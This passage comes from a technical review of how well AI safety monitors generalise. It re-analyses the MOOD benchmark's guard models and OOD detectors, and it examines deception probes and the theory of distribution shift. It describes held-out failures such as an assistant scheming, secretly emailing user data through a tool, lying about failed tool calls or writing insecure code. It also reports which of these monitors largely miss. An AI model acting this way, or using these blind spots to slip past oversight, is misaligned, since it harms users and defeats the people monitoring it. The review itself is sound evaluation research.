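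| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to hide it | 1,006 | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool calls | The assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone | 1,488 | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | The assistant invents a tool or claims that a failed call succeeded | 1,458 | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with a security hole | 1,998 | 0.0% |

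This guard model's recall averages 31.3% on the seven held-out sets. Feng and colleagues report an average of 38.8% and describe it as performance on unfamiliar failures, but their average also includes the one familiar set. Unless noted otherwise, the averages below are recalculated from the seven held-out sets.

Recall averaged 56.6% on the three sets that take their prompts from HH-RLHF (controlling replies, flattery and scheming) and 12.4% on the four with unfamiliar prompts. Familiar prompts may explain only part of this gap, because replies in those three sets often contain ordinary harmful advice as well. In one scheming example, the assistant tells an angry driver to calm down by walking along the side of the road. In a controlling example, it suggests that a shopper without a receipt lie to the store. A guard model that has learned to recognise bad advice can flag such replies even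 if it has learned nothing about scheming or control.

The insecure code contains no such clue. In one example, the assistant completes a small program for tracking car repairs by copying text from a web address straight into a database command. An attacker could use this to delete other people's records. The reply contains only code, and recognising the danger requires some knowledge of programming.

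The audit described earlier supports the claim that most of these failures are absent from training. The evidence is weakest for controlling replies, which had the highest match rate in the training data and also the highest recall. For the other sets, match rates predict recall poorly. The judge found about ten times as many matches for jailbreaks as for flattery, but recall on the two was similar.

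The audit also found an apparent labelling error in the test data. One conversation in the flattery set is a plain answer about a recipe for parmesan puffs, with no praise in it. The judge marked it as not matching its label, which Feng and colleagues present as a failure of the judge's rules. The judge's verdict seems correct, and a guard model that passes this conversation should not lose credit for it. Such errors must be rare, because the judge marked 100.0% of the sampled flattery conversations as matching, after rounding. They therefore cannot explain why the guard model missed half the set.

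### Adding an alarm for unfamiliar conversations

An OOD detector flags inputs for being unlike the training data, whether or not they look harmful. Feng and colleagues hoped that one would catch failures that the guard model mistakes for safe behaviour. They combined the two scores in a weighted sum:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

S_guard is the guard model's score before conversion to a probability, so it can be negative, and S_OOD is a novelty score such as perplexity or Mahalanobis distance. The weight λ sets how much novelty counts. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate. They did not use held-out failures to choose λ, which keeps the test fair. However, this choice guarantees that recall on familiar unsafe conversations does not fall, so the combined monitor's 91.1% recall on them is not independent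 evidence that adding the novelty score does no harm.

An invented example shows how the sum works, with λ = 0.1 and a threshold of 9:

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmless chat | −4 | 70 | 3 | No |
| Familiar harmful chat | 3 | 75 | 10.5 | Yes |
| Lie about a failed tool call | −4 | 140 | 10 | Yes |
| Harmless chat in Swahili | −4 | 140 | 10 | Yes |

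The monitor catches the lie because the lie is far from the training data, and it flags the Swahili chat for the same reason. Adding the two scores also differs from flagging an input whenever either score is high, because a confident "safe" from the guard model can cancel out a large distance. If the guard model gave the lie a score of −6, the total would be 8 and the lie would pass.

Adding both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance raises the published average, which includes the familiar set, from 38.8% to 45.7%. On the seven held-out sets alone, the average rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. Including the familiar set therefore overstates how well the monitor catches unfamiliar failures and slightly understates how much the detectors help.

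| Held-out failure | Guard model | With both detectors | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 89.7% | +7.0 | +8% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% | +10.0 | +20% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | +23.7 | +51% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | +14.3 | +39% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | −0.6 | −21% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | +0.1 | +17% |
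| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | +0.6 | Undefined |

Almost all of the improvement is on failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. On the three sets that the guard model missed almost entirely, the detectors changed recall by less than one percentage point. Mahalanobis distance alone did better, with recall of 8.5% on hidden tool calls, 2.7% on missing tools and 1.8% on insecure code. Adding perplexity lowered all three figures, probably because these conversations contain few unusual tokens, which have little effect on the average.

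Relative gains can make the Mahalanobis detector look most helpful where it adds little recall. To explain when the detector helps, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, built on Qwen2.5-32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. The tool and code conversations lay far from that line and had the largest relative gains. Recall on missing tools rose sixfold, and the relative gain on insecure code was infinite because recall started from zero. But these gains were only 3.0 and 3.2 percentage points, compared with 22.2 for jailbreaks. The larger monitor still missed about 1,934 of the 1,998 conversations with insecure code. Someone deciding whether to rely on the monitor needs the gain in percentage points, because it shows how many more failures the monitor catches.

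Surprisingly, the detector missed many conversations that look unfamiliar on a plot, even though it was built to flag such conversations. The guard model may have rated code as so safe that its score cancelled out the distance. Alternatively, the conversations may be less unusual by Mahalanobis distance than they look in a plot with few dimensions. The detectors' recall without the guard model would help distinguish these explanations, but the published results cover only the detectors combined with the guard model.

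Feng and colleagues also tested an ensemble of five guard models, which did slightly worse than a single one, averaging 29.5%. They then prompted an instruction-tuned model, with no specialised safety training, to rate how well each conversation followed a list of written principles. With Gemma 2 9B, this caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, about five times as many as the guard model. With the five other base models, it caught nothing in any test set. The prompted model sometimes gave safe conversations very bad ratings, and if more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst possible rating, no threshold can flag anything without exceeding the allowed false positive rate.

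### Larger models and stricter thresholds

Feng and colleagues report that a small monitor with OOD detectors matches or outperforms a guard model 20 times larger. The averages over the seven held-out sets support this for one of the two model families:

| Base model | Guard model alone | With both detectors | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | +7.7 |
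| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | +8.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | +6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | +7.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | +0.4 |

The smallest Qwen monitor with detectors slightly outperforms the largest Qwen guard model without them, but the smallest Gemma monitor with detectors scores 5.5 points below the largest Gemma guard model. The detectors barely improve Gemma 2 27B. Feng and colleagues suggest that this model needed different training settings from the smaller ones.

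Recall on a particular failure may fall as models get larger, even when the average rises. The smallest Qwen guard model caught 35.8% of the scheming conversations, and the largest caught 24.8%. Recall on insecure code, the hardest set, rounded to zero for all six guard models, so making the model larger within this range did not help there.

How much the detectors help also depends on how many false alarms an operator accepts. The figures below are the published averages for Gemma 2 9B, and these averages include the familiar set.

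| False positive rate on familiar safe chats | Guard model | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 50.2% |

The 44.8% comes from an appendix and differs slightly from the 45.7% in the main results. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, which is closer to what high-traffic monitors need, the detectors add only 1.8 points. Feng and colleagues chose λ at a rate of 1%, so choosing it again at 0.5% might recover some of the benefit.

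### False alarms on harmless novelty

All these thresholds limit false alarms on familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues measured false alarms on unfamiliar ones with the 500 harmless chats they had machine-translated into Swahili.

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average recall on held-out failures | Harmless Swahili chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Guard model + perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
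| Guard model + Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard model + both | 39.2% | 97.8% |
| Guard model + a prompted model's stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |

Mahalanobis distance adds 1.8 points more recall than perplexity, but it flags nine times as many Swahili chats. The last row uses an instruction-tuned model that outputs its confidence about whether a conversation is acceptable. This adds only 2.7 points of recall, with few false alarms on Swahili. It is also less dependable across base models and lowered recall on Qwen2.5 1.5B.

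The burden of these false alarms depends on how much harmless traffic is unfamiliar. Suppose an operator receives a million harmless conversations and 1% of them are in a language absent from the reference data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the 990,000 familiar conversations produce 9,900 false alarms. The monitor with Mahalanobis distance adds 9,840 from the 10,000 unfamiliar ones, which almost doubles the reviewers' work. It also blocks or delays nearly everyone who writes in that language.

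Adding the 20 harmless Swahili chats to the detector's reference data reduces the share flagged to 7.6% and the extra false alarms in this example from 9,840 to 760. The published average recall stayed at 44.8%, but the MOOD test sets contain no harmful conversations in Swahili. The added examples may also have made the detector less likely to flag harmful Swahili chats, and recall on the existing test sets would not reveal this.

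Developers can add examples of Swahili only after they notice that people write in it, and every other harmless novelty will keep causing false alarms until someone collects examples of it. Swahili is the only harmless novelty in MOOD. The benchmark has no honest conversations with failed tool calls, no secure answers to programming questions and no harmless requests in a letter-substitution code. Some of the 23.7-point gain on jailbreaks may therefore come from flagging strange formatting, and a monitor that does this would also flag people who use codes for fun. Testing on a harmless counterpart to each test set would show how much of the added recall comes from distinguishing harmful novelty from harmless novelty.

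### A filter said to work in 14 languages

The results on Swahili seem to conflict with a claim by Ganguly and colleagues. They report that T3, their filter that learns only from safe prompts, works in more than 14 languages after training on English text alone. For one benchmark of toxic prompts, its AUC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages tested. The two studies measured different things, however:

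| | Swahili test in MOOD | Multilingual test of T3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | None | Up to 800 prompts in each language |
| Harmless inputs | 500 chats in Swahili | One pool of safe prompts for all languages |
| Threshold | Exceeded by 1% of familiar safe chats | None, since the AUC covers all thresholds |
| Result | Share of harmless chats flagged | How well harmful prompts rank above the safe pool |

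One test of T3 compares toxic prompts in Polish with safe prompts from a collection called OpenAssistant. Ganguly and colleagues don't describe a set of harmless Polish prompts, so a filter could do very well just by recognising the language. Language cannot be the whole explanation, because the AUC was about as high for English. But the toxic and safe prompts also come from different collections, so the filter may be relying on other differences between them.

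OpenAssistant contains prompts in many languages. If Ganguly and colleagues did not restrict it to English, the filter's training data included safe examples in some of the languages they tested it on. Including those examples would be a sensible way to build a filter, but it would undermine the claim that English examples are enough.

Even an AUC of 0.98 doesn't guarantee good recall at a strict threshold. Ganguly and colleagues' other main measure is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the harmful prompts in a given benchmark. For one version of T3, this rate was 2.0% on a set of offensive messages, 17.3% on AdvBench, 58.5% on HarmBench and 87.6% on BeaverTails. MOOD sets its thresholds using only familiar safe conversations, but finding these thresholds requires harmful examples from each benchmark, which an operator preparing for an unknown attack doesn't have.

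The same difficulty affects T3's results on programming. Its AUC for harmful prompts about code was above 0.995, whereas MOOD's combined monitor caught almost none of the insecure code. But Ganguly and colleagues compared the harmful programming prompts with general safe prompts, so a filter that flagged every programming question could score nearly as well. They also tested T3 on harmless prompts that sound alarming, but first trained it on 3,500 prompts of the same kind. Even with this training, the better version flagged 22.2% of the harmless test prompts at the threshold that caught 95% of the harmful ones.

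Another of their experiments shows that an OOD detector cannot replace a guard model, because a classifier needs labels to separate harmful replies from safe ones that look much like them. They treated the preferred replies in HH-RLHF as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method they tried did much better than chance at telling them apart, because the two kinds of reply are very similar and the preferred ones also contain plenty of toxic language. MOOD takes its prompts from the same collection but uses newly written replies. On MOOD, a guard model trained on labelled examples caught 90.8% of harm of the kinds it had seen in training.

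An evaluator could find out whether T3 transfers between languages by translating the same harmful and harmless prompts into each language, setting one threshold on safe English prompts, and reporting recall and the false positive rate for each language. MOOD's monitors need to be tested on the harmful prompts, and T3 on the harmless ones.

### Training on other failures

Training the guard model on more kinds of failure is an alternative to using an OOD detector, and may help the model generalise better to the kinds still missing from its training data. Feng and colleagues tested this by moving some of MOOD's test sets into the training data. For each held-out kind of failure, they compared two ways of using the other six.

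The "all-but-one" condition used a single guard model trained on the original data plus the six failures that were not held out. The "union" condition used six guard models, each trained on the original data plus one of those six failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the models flagged it. Both conditions benefit if the held-out failure resembles one of the others. If the single model still does better, training on several failures together must have taught it something that separate training did not.

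| Held-out failure | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one | Original model with both OOD detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
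| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% | 39.2% |

The single model did much better than the union on scheming and hidden tool calls, and about as well or worse on most of the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied training data helps with some failures but is not a dependable solution. Results for the five other base models support this. For all six models, all-but-one training beat the union on scheming but not on controlling replies. For two of the Gemma models, it left recall on controlling replies lower than in the original guard model.

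The comparison puts the model trained on varied data at a disadvantage, though. Each of the six models in the union has its own threshold and wrongly flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. If they flag different conversations, the union's false positive rate could be as high as 6%, compared with 1% for the all-but-one model. Setting both to the same overall false positive rate would lower the union's recall and might turn some of its narrow wins into losses.

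On average, varied training data also improved recall more than OOD detection did. All-but-one training raised recall by 20.5 points over the original guard model, while adding both detectors raised it by 7.9. Most of the difference comes from scheming and the two tool sets. The detectors did slightly better on controlling replies and flattery, and clearly better on jailbreaks. The published results do not include a monitor with both varied training data and OOD detectors, although a developer would probably want to use both.

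Some of the gain on the tool sets may come from a shortcut. Every conversation in those two sets is unsafe, so a guard model trained on one of them can learn that tool calls are a sign of harm. It would then flag conversations in the other set without recognising the deception, and would flag honest uses of tools too. Training on hidden tool calls alone raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, which this shortcut or real generalisation could explain equally well. Honest conversations with tool calls, labelled "safe", would distinguish the two explanations.

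The experiment changes the amount of training data as well as its variety. All-but-one training adds about 8,000 to 9,700 unsafe conversations, depending on which failure is missing, while each model in the union gets 583 to 2,203. A control could add the same number of conversations from a single kind of failure, or more unsafe conversations of the original kind. If recall on scheming rose just as much with this control, variety would not explain the gain.

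### Deception probes in new styles

Deception probes are trained to judge whether a language model is being deceptive. Research on them distinguishes variety in style from variety in the misbehaviour itself. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained such probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. The model answered the same factual questions under instructions to be honest or to give false answers. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.998 on ordinary test answers.

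Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. The average AUC fell to 0.759 for the 4B model and to 0.485, about chance, for the 27B model. To see whether varied training would help, Kumar trained new probes on plain answers and four of the styles, then tested them on the other four. The AUC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model.

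A rise from 0.485 to 0.983 would be remarkable, but most of it did not come from the varied styles. The later experiment on the 27B model read the activations from a different layer, the 34th instead of the 27th. In that experiment, a probe trained only on plain answers already had an AUC of 0.921 on the unseen styles:

| | 4B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain answers | 0.916 | 0.921 |
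| Trained on plain answers and four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Varied training therefore added about 0.06. This gain is still useful, since the share of wrongly ordered pairs of honest and deceptive answers fell from 7.9% to 1.7% for the larger model. But Kumar's conclusion that the 27B probe collapsed entirely because of narrow training data does not follow, because changing the layer seems to have made a much bigger difference. An experiment that kept the layer at 27 and varied only the training styles could measure the two effects separately.

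The probes may also be detecting instructions to deceive rather than deception itself, as Kumar concludes. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions, and the probes scored these as high as the successful lies. In the style experiment, those instructions were present throughout and only the manner of speaking changed, which may be why probes trained on a few styles generalised to others.

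### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

The same study found much poorer transfer between kinds of deception. Kumar trained separate probes on false answers to factual questions, deception in role-play, and answers that contradict what the model otherwise appears to believe. For the 27B model, the AUCs were as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
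|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.147 is worse than chance and means the probe scored honest answers above deceptive ones in about 85% of pairs. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC to 0.853, but knowing to reverse them would require labelled examples of the new kind of deception. Kumar tested whether the probes had read the wrong layer for the new task by retraining them at the layer that worked best for it, but the average did not improve.

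Using more directions in the activations has not been shown to solve this either. A probe restricted to the single direction in which the activations varied most had an AUC between 0.609 and 0.804 on false answers, depending on the model. With the top five directions, the AUC was at least 0.908 for every model, and with the top 50 it was at least 0.994, so the information is spread over several directions. But Kumar chose the directions using the same kind of deception as in the test, so the result does not show that a well-chosen set would work on another kind.

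Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, asked whether the right training instructions could produce a probe that works on many kinds of deception. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B using contrasting instructions, such as to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. The researchers supplied the model's reply, a factual statement, and the probe read the activations before the statement was complete. The probe therefore had to detect the effect of the instructions, because the text so far did not establish whether the statement was true.

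Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Adding facts about new subjects is thus unlikely to help these probes much. Changing the instructions to target, say, concealment or lying under pressure can help a great deal, as the averages over ten deception datasets show:

| Probe | Average AUC |
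|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Single probe chosen for its average performance | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results on that dataset. Picking the highest score from many probes also tends to overstate performance by chance. If 16 equally good probes had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest measured AUC would exceed the true value by about 0.05 on average.

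When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so luck does not fully explain its lead. But choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the kind of deception it must detect, so it does not help with a kind that nobody has seen.

They also tested whether the name of a kind of deception is enough to choose a probe for it. They generated a test set for each of 16 kinds and tested the probe designed for that kind on it. This matched probe beat the standard one in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, where chance would give about 3. Knowing the kind of deception therefore helps in choosing a probe, but in the other 8 cases at least three other probes did better than the matched one.

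A developer could run several targeted probes together, but this would cause more false alarms. Many of the 16 probes gave highly correlated scores, so a handful might cover most of them.

### Whether variety helps more with style than with kind

Taken at face value, these studies suggest that varied training prepares a classifier for new styles more reliably than for new kinds of failure. Kumar's probes improved on three of the four unseen styles at both model sizes and were already nearly perfect on the fourth. After training on other failures, Feng and colleagues' guard models improved a great deal on scheming but hardly at all on insecure code.

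The evidence does not establish this, because the experiments differ in more than the kind of variety. Kumar never trained a probe on two kinds of deception and tested it on the third, so the poor transfer between kinds was observed only in probes trained on a single kind. The style results are AUCs, while MOOD measures recall at a 1% false positive rate, a much harder standard.

A new style and a new kind of failure plausibly affect a classifier differently. A new style changes only what surrounds the signs of harm, so varied examples can teach a classifier to ignore the surroundings. A new kind of failure may change the signs themselves. Bad advice from a scheming assistant resembles bad advice from any other source, but a faulty database command has little in common with either. If so, a classifier should generalise better to a new failure the more features that failure shares with those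 in the training data, which fits MOOD's results.

A direct test would train three guard models on the same number of examples. The first would be trained on one kind of failure in many styles, the second on many kinds of failure in one style, and the third on one kind of failure in one style. Each model would then be tested on a failure from its training in new styles and on new failures in a style from its training, with harmless counterparts for both. Each model's threshold would be set to give the same false positive rate on familiar safe conversations. MOOD's data could supply the failures, and a language model could rewrite them in different styles.

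## Why these splits can miss truly unfamiliar inputs

Evaluators use distant strata, held-out groups and later attacks mainly to learn how a classifier will handle inputs that nobody has foreseen. Getting from the test results to such a prediction takes an argument:

1. The evaluator measured recall on strata of increasing novelty.
2. Recall changes with novelty in a regular way.
3. Therefore, the evaluator can estimate recall on unforeseen inputs by extending the trend.

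Suppose recall is 95%, 88% and 81% on strata with novelty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If it keeps falling by 7 points for each 0.1 increase in novelty, it will be 67% at a score of 0.5. To apply this trend to unforeseen inputs, the evaluator must also know roughly what score they will have, which nobody can check before they arrive.

Some evidence suggests that performance tends to fall as inputs become less like the training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, trained models to predict the energy of crystals. Average error tended to fall as the number of similar crystals in the training data rose, although individual errors varied widely. CLIP's accuracy on sketches also rose with their similarity to training images. But the classifier trained on film reviews did slightly better on business reviews, so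 the pattern does not always hold, even among inputs that researchers have tested.

### Held-out groups come from known failures

The failures in MOOD were already known when Feng and colleagues built the benchmark. The "controlling replies" set, for example, was inspired by a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife. To build such a test set, someone has to describe the failure, collect or write examples and label them. They can't include failures that nobody has noticed or that people don't recognise when they read the conversation. If such failures are also harder for classifiers to detect, average recall on known failures will overstate overall recall.

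Feng and colleagues argue that leaving known failures out of the training data closely imitates an unforeseen failure. Researchers understand the omitted failure, but the classifier has no labelled examples of it, just as it would have none of a failure nobody has discovered yet. This argument is sound as long as future failures resemble past ones.

Even then, seven past failures support only a vague prediction. If the next failure comes from the same process as the seven in MOOD, each of the eight is equally likely to have the lowest recall, and equally likely to have the highest. The next failure's recall therefore has a 75% chance of falling between the lowest and highest already measured. For MOOD's guard model, that range is zero to 82.7%.

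The seven failures are not independent. Two involve tool calls, and Feng and colleagues say they designed the test sets to differ from the training data, not from each other. Testing on later jailbreaks partly avoids this problem, because attackers rather than evaluators choose the exploits. But someone still has to notice an exploit before it can enter a test set.

### A classifier's features can hide what is new

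Evaluators often compute novelty from the classifier's own activations. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes how this can fail through feature collapse, in which a network maps new and familiar inputs to the same place in its feature space. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) attributes feature collapse to the way classifiers learn, since discarding much of the input can improve performance on the training data.

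A better distance formula cannot solve the problem. Let φ(x) be the features of input x, and let the novelty score be any function g of those features:

s(x) = g(φ(x))

If a new input x and a familiar input r have the same features, they get the same novelty score, s(x) = s(r), for every choice of g. The classifier's output also depends on its final features, so it gives both inputs the same harm score. If r is a safe conversation that the classifier passes, the classifier will also pass x, even if x is harmful. An evaluator who relies on this novelty score would then put x in the familiar stratum and expect high recall there, although the classifier is certain to miss x.

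Li and colleagues add that only a few feature dimensions help distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. A model typically can't identify these dimensions without examples of the new inputs.

MOOD may be an example. In the plot of guard-model activations described earlier, the flattery and controlling conversations lay along the same line as familiar safe and unsafe ones. Feng and colleagues believe this happened because the model's activations had lost distinctions that didn't matter in training, though it could also mean that these conversations are not very new.

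They did not test this explanation directly. The plot leaves out most directions in the activations, so conversations that overlap in it may be far apart in the full space. Another of their experiments gives some evidence. They computed Mahalanobis distance from the activations of Gemma 2 9B before and after safety training, and added each distance to the guard model's score. The table gives average recall on the seven held-out failures, recalculated without the familiar set. The guard model alone averages 31.3%.

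| Activations used for the distance | Average over tokens | Maximum over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 32.0% | 32.7% | 32.1% |
| After safety training | 31.9% | 33.4% | 38.1% |

The earlier activations did worse at the last token and about the same otherwise, but they should have worked better if safety training had erased the signs of novelty. However, these distances increase with harm as well as novelty, so safety training may have helped by making harm easier to recognise, even if it also erased some signs of novelty.

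The collapse was not complete, since in the Swahili test a distance based on the same last-token activations flagged almost every harmless Swahili chat. Some loss of detail is also useful, because a guard model that treats a flattering endorsement of a bad plan like any other bad advice will catch it. The loss is dangerous when the model treats a new harm like something safe.

Researchers can train a network under a constraint that keeps the features of different inputs apart. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports a test in which new and familiar inputs had overlapping densities in an ordinary feature space but not in one trained with such a constraint. A new input with the same features as a familiar one would have the same density, so the lack of overlap rules out such collapse for the inputs tested, but not for others. Evaluators can also measure novelty with a separate embedding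 model, which may retain details that the classifier discards but will miss some differences itself.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Even if the features have lost no information, an evaluator who calls inputs new when they have low probability density still has to choose coordinates, and that choice can reverse which inputs count as new. The earlier example of prompt lengths showed this by counting. The change-of-variables formula gives the general rule, which Le Lan and Dinh use to prove their result.

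Let x be a single activation with density p(x), and let z = f(x) be a reversible change of coordinate. A short interval of width w around x contains a probability of about p(x)w. The change stretches the interval to a width of about |f′(x)|w, where f′ is the slope of f. The interval still contains the same probability, so its density becomes:

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so high values are more common than low ones. The table compares two inputs, x = 0.1 and x = 0.9, in three coordinates.

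| Coordinate | Density formula | Input with x = 0.1 | Input with x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 2x / 2x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 2x / 4x³ = 1/(2x²) | 50 | 0.62 |

The first coordinate makes the input at 0.1 look unusual, the second makes the two inputs look equally typical, and the third makes the input at 0.9 look unusual. Changing between these coordinates loses no information, because anyone can recover x from x² or x⁴.

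The same method can produce any ranking. To give each input a chosen positive density s(x), use the coordinate

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt

A reversible change of variable with slope p(x)/s(x) turns the density p(x) into s(x), because the new density is p(x) divided by the slope. Le Lan and Dinh prove that this works in any number of dimensions, provided that s is continuous and stays above some positive minimum. They also show that converting the data to a standard distribution doesn't remove the problem, because in two or more dimensions a reversible change can swap the densities of a typical point and an unusual one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

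Mahalanobis distance avoids part of this difficulty. Rotating or rescaling the activations doesn't affect it, because the covariance matrix changes to match. But nonlinear transformations do affect it, and neural network layers apply them. A prompt can therefore look typical at one layer and unusual at the next.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their proof does not apply directly to discrete data such as text, where renaming a token doesn't change its probability. But a prompt's perplexity still depends on how someone chooses to divide it into tokens. Suppose two language models give a prompt the same total probability, 2⁻²⁰, but one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 20. Its perplexity is 4 under the first model and 2 under the second.

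A better solution is to compare the density of the reference data, p, with the density of some background data, q. A change of coordinate divides both by the same slope, so p/q stays the same. The novelty score described earlier, the difference between two language models' log probabilities, is one such comparison. The evaluator must choose the background data, a choice that Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. There is little to base that guess on for inputs that nobody has foreseen.

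Predictions made by extending a trend also depend on the scale used for distance, even when evaluators agree on which inputs are furthest from the training data. Suppose recall is 90%, 80% and 70% at distances of 10, 20 and 40. An evaluator who plots recall against distance and extends the line through the last two points will predict 10% at a distance of 160. One who uses the logarithm of distance will see recall fall by 10 points with each doubling and predict 50%. Both use the same strata and measurements, and the data provide little reason to prefer one scale.

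### Groups with different names can lie close together

A held-out group may also be less novel than its name suggests. Li, Rubungo and colleagues tested this on more than 700 tasks in materials science. For each task, they removed a group of crystals from training, such as all those containing magnesium or those with a certain symmetry, and used it as the test set.

The models did surprisingly well even when their training data had no examples of how an element bonds with others. The researchers left out one element at a time from one large database and measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. A neural network scored above 0.95 on 85% of the elements, and a simpler model made of decision trees did so on 68%.

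To find out why, the researchers projected each model's representations of the crystals onto a two-dimensional map. They counted a test crystal as covered if the density of training crystals around it was above a fixed threshold.

| Crystals left out of training | Share covered by the training data |
|---|---|
| Those with any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Those with five or more elements | 92% |
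| Those containing magnesium | 76% |
| Those containing oxygen | 13% |

Most of the groups chosen as unfamiliar were in fact similar to the training data. For example, nearly all the crystals with five or more elements fell within the range the training data covered, though an earlier study had treated good predictions for them as a sign of an emergent ability in large models. In the oxygen group, by contrast, the training data did not cover 87% of the crystals. R² was close to zero for those crystals and above 0.9 for some of the others.

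Safety data can have the same problem. When Islam and Surdeanu left one misinformation topic out of their classifier's training data, another misinformation topic remained under a different label. A high score on a held-out topic may therefore show only that the classifier can handle small variations on its training data.

The materials results also suggest that a trend on covered inputs may not hold on uncovered ones. More training data steadily reduced errors on crystals with five or more elements. But increasing the training data from 10,000 to a million crystals raised the error fivefold on crystals containing hydrogen, most of which lay outside the covered region. An evaluator who had looked only at covered groups would have predicted an improvement on these crystals too.

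Evaluators can split each held-out group into inputs that closely resemble the training data (covered) and inputs that don't (uncovered), then report recall for both. This would remove much of the false reassurance that comes from assuming a group is unfamiliar because it was held out by name. But whether an input counts as covered depends on the features used to compare it with the training data. If those features fail to distinguish a new input from familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse, the new input can look covered. Good results on covered inputs are still useful, because some of the unexpected inputs in real traffic will probably also be small variations on the training data.

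### What learning theory can guarantee

Distance from the training data only partly explains why models fail on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Rubungo and colleagues attributed the poor predictions for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen mainly to chemistry, because composition affects energy in compounds of these elements in a way that the models could not learn from other elements. A safety classifier faces a similar problem if a feature that was harmless in training signals harm in new conversations.

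A theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, treats these two problems separately. Call the training distribution the source, S, and the new distribution the target, T. For a classifier h chosen from a set of possible classifiers H, the theorem states:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the classifier's error rates on the target and the source. The source error is easy to estimate from ordinary test data. The full version adds a term for the uncertainty in estimating d from a limited sample.

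The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the two distributions can make classifiers disagree. For every pair of classifiers h and h′ in H, compare how often they disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. The divergence is twice the largest difference:

d(S, T) = 2 max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|

This requires inputs from the target but no labels.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H can achieve on the two distributions:

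λ = min [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)] over all h in H

If λ is small, at least one classifier in H works well on both. If it is large, none does.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. That rate is at most the rate at which they disagree on the source plus ½ d(S, T). Their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if h has a source error of 2%, ½ d(S, T) is 10% and λ is 3%, the target error of h is at most 15%.

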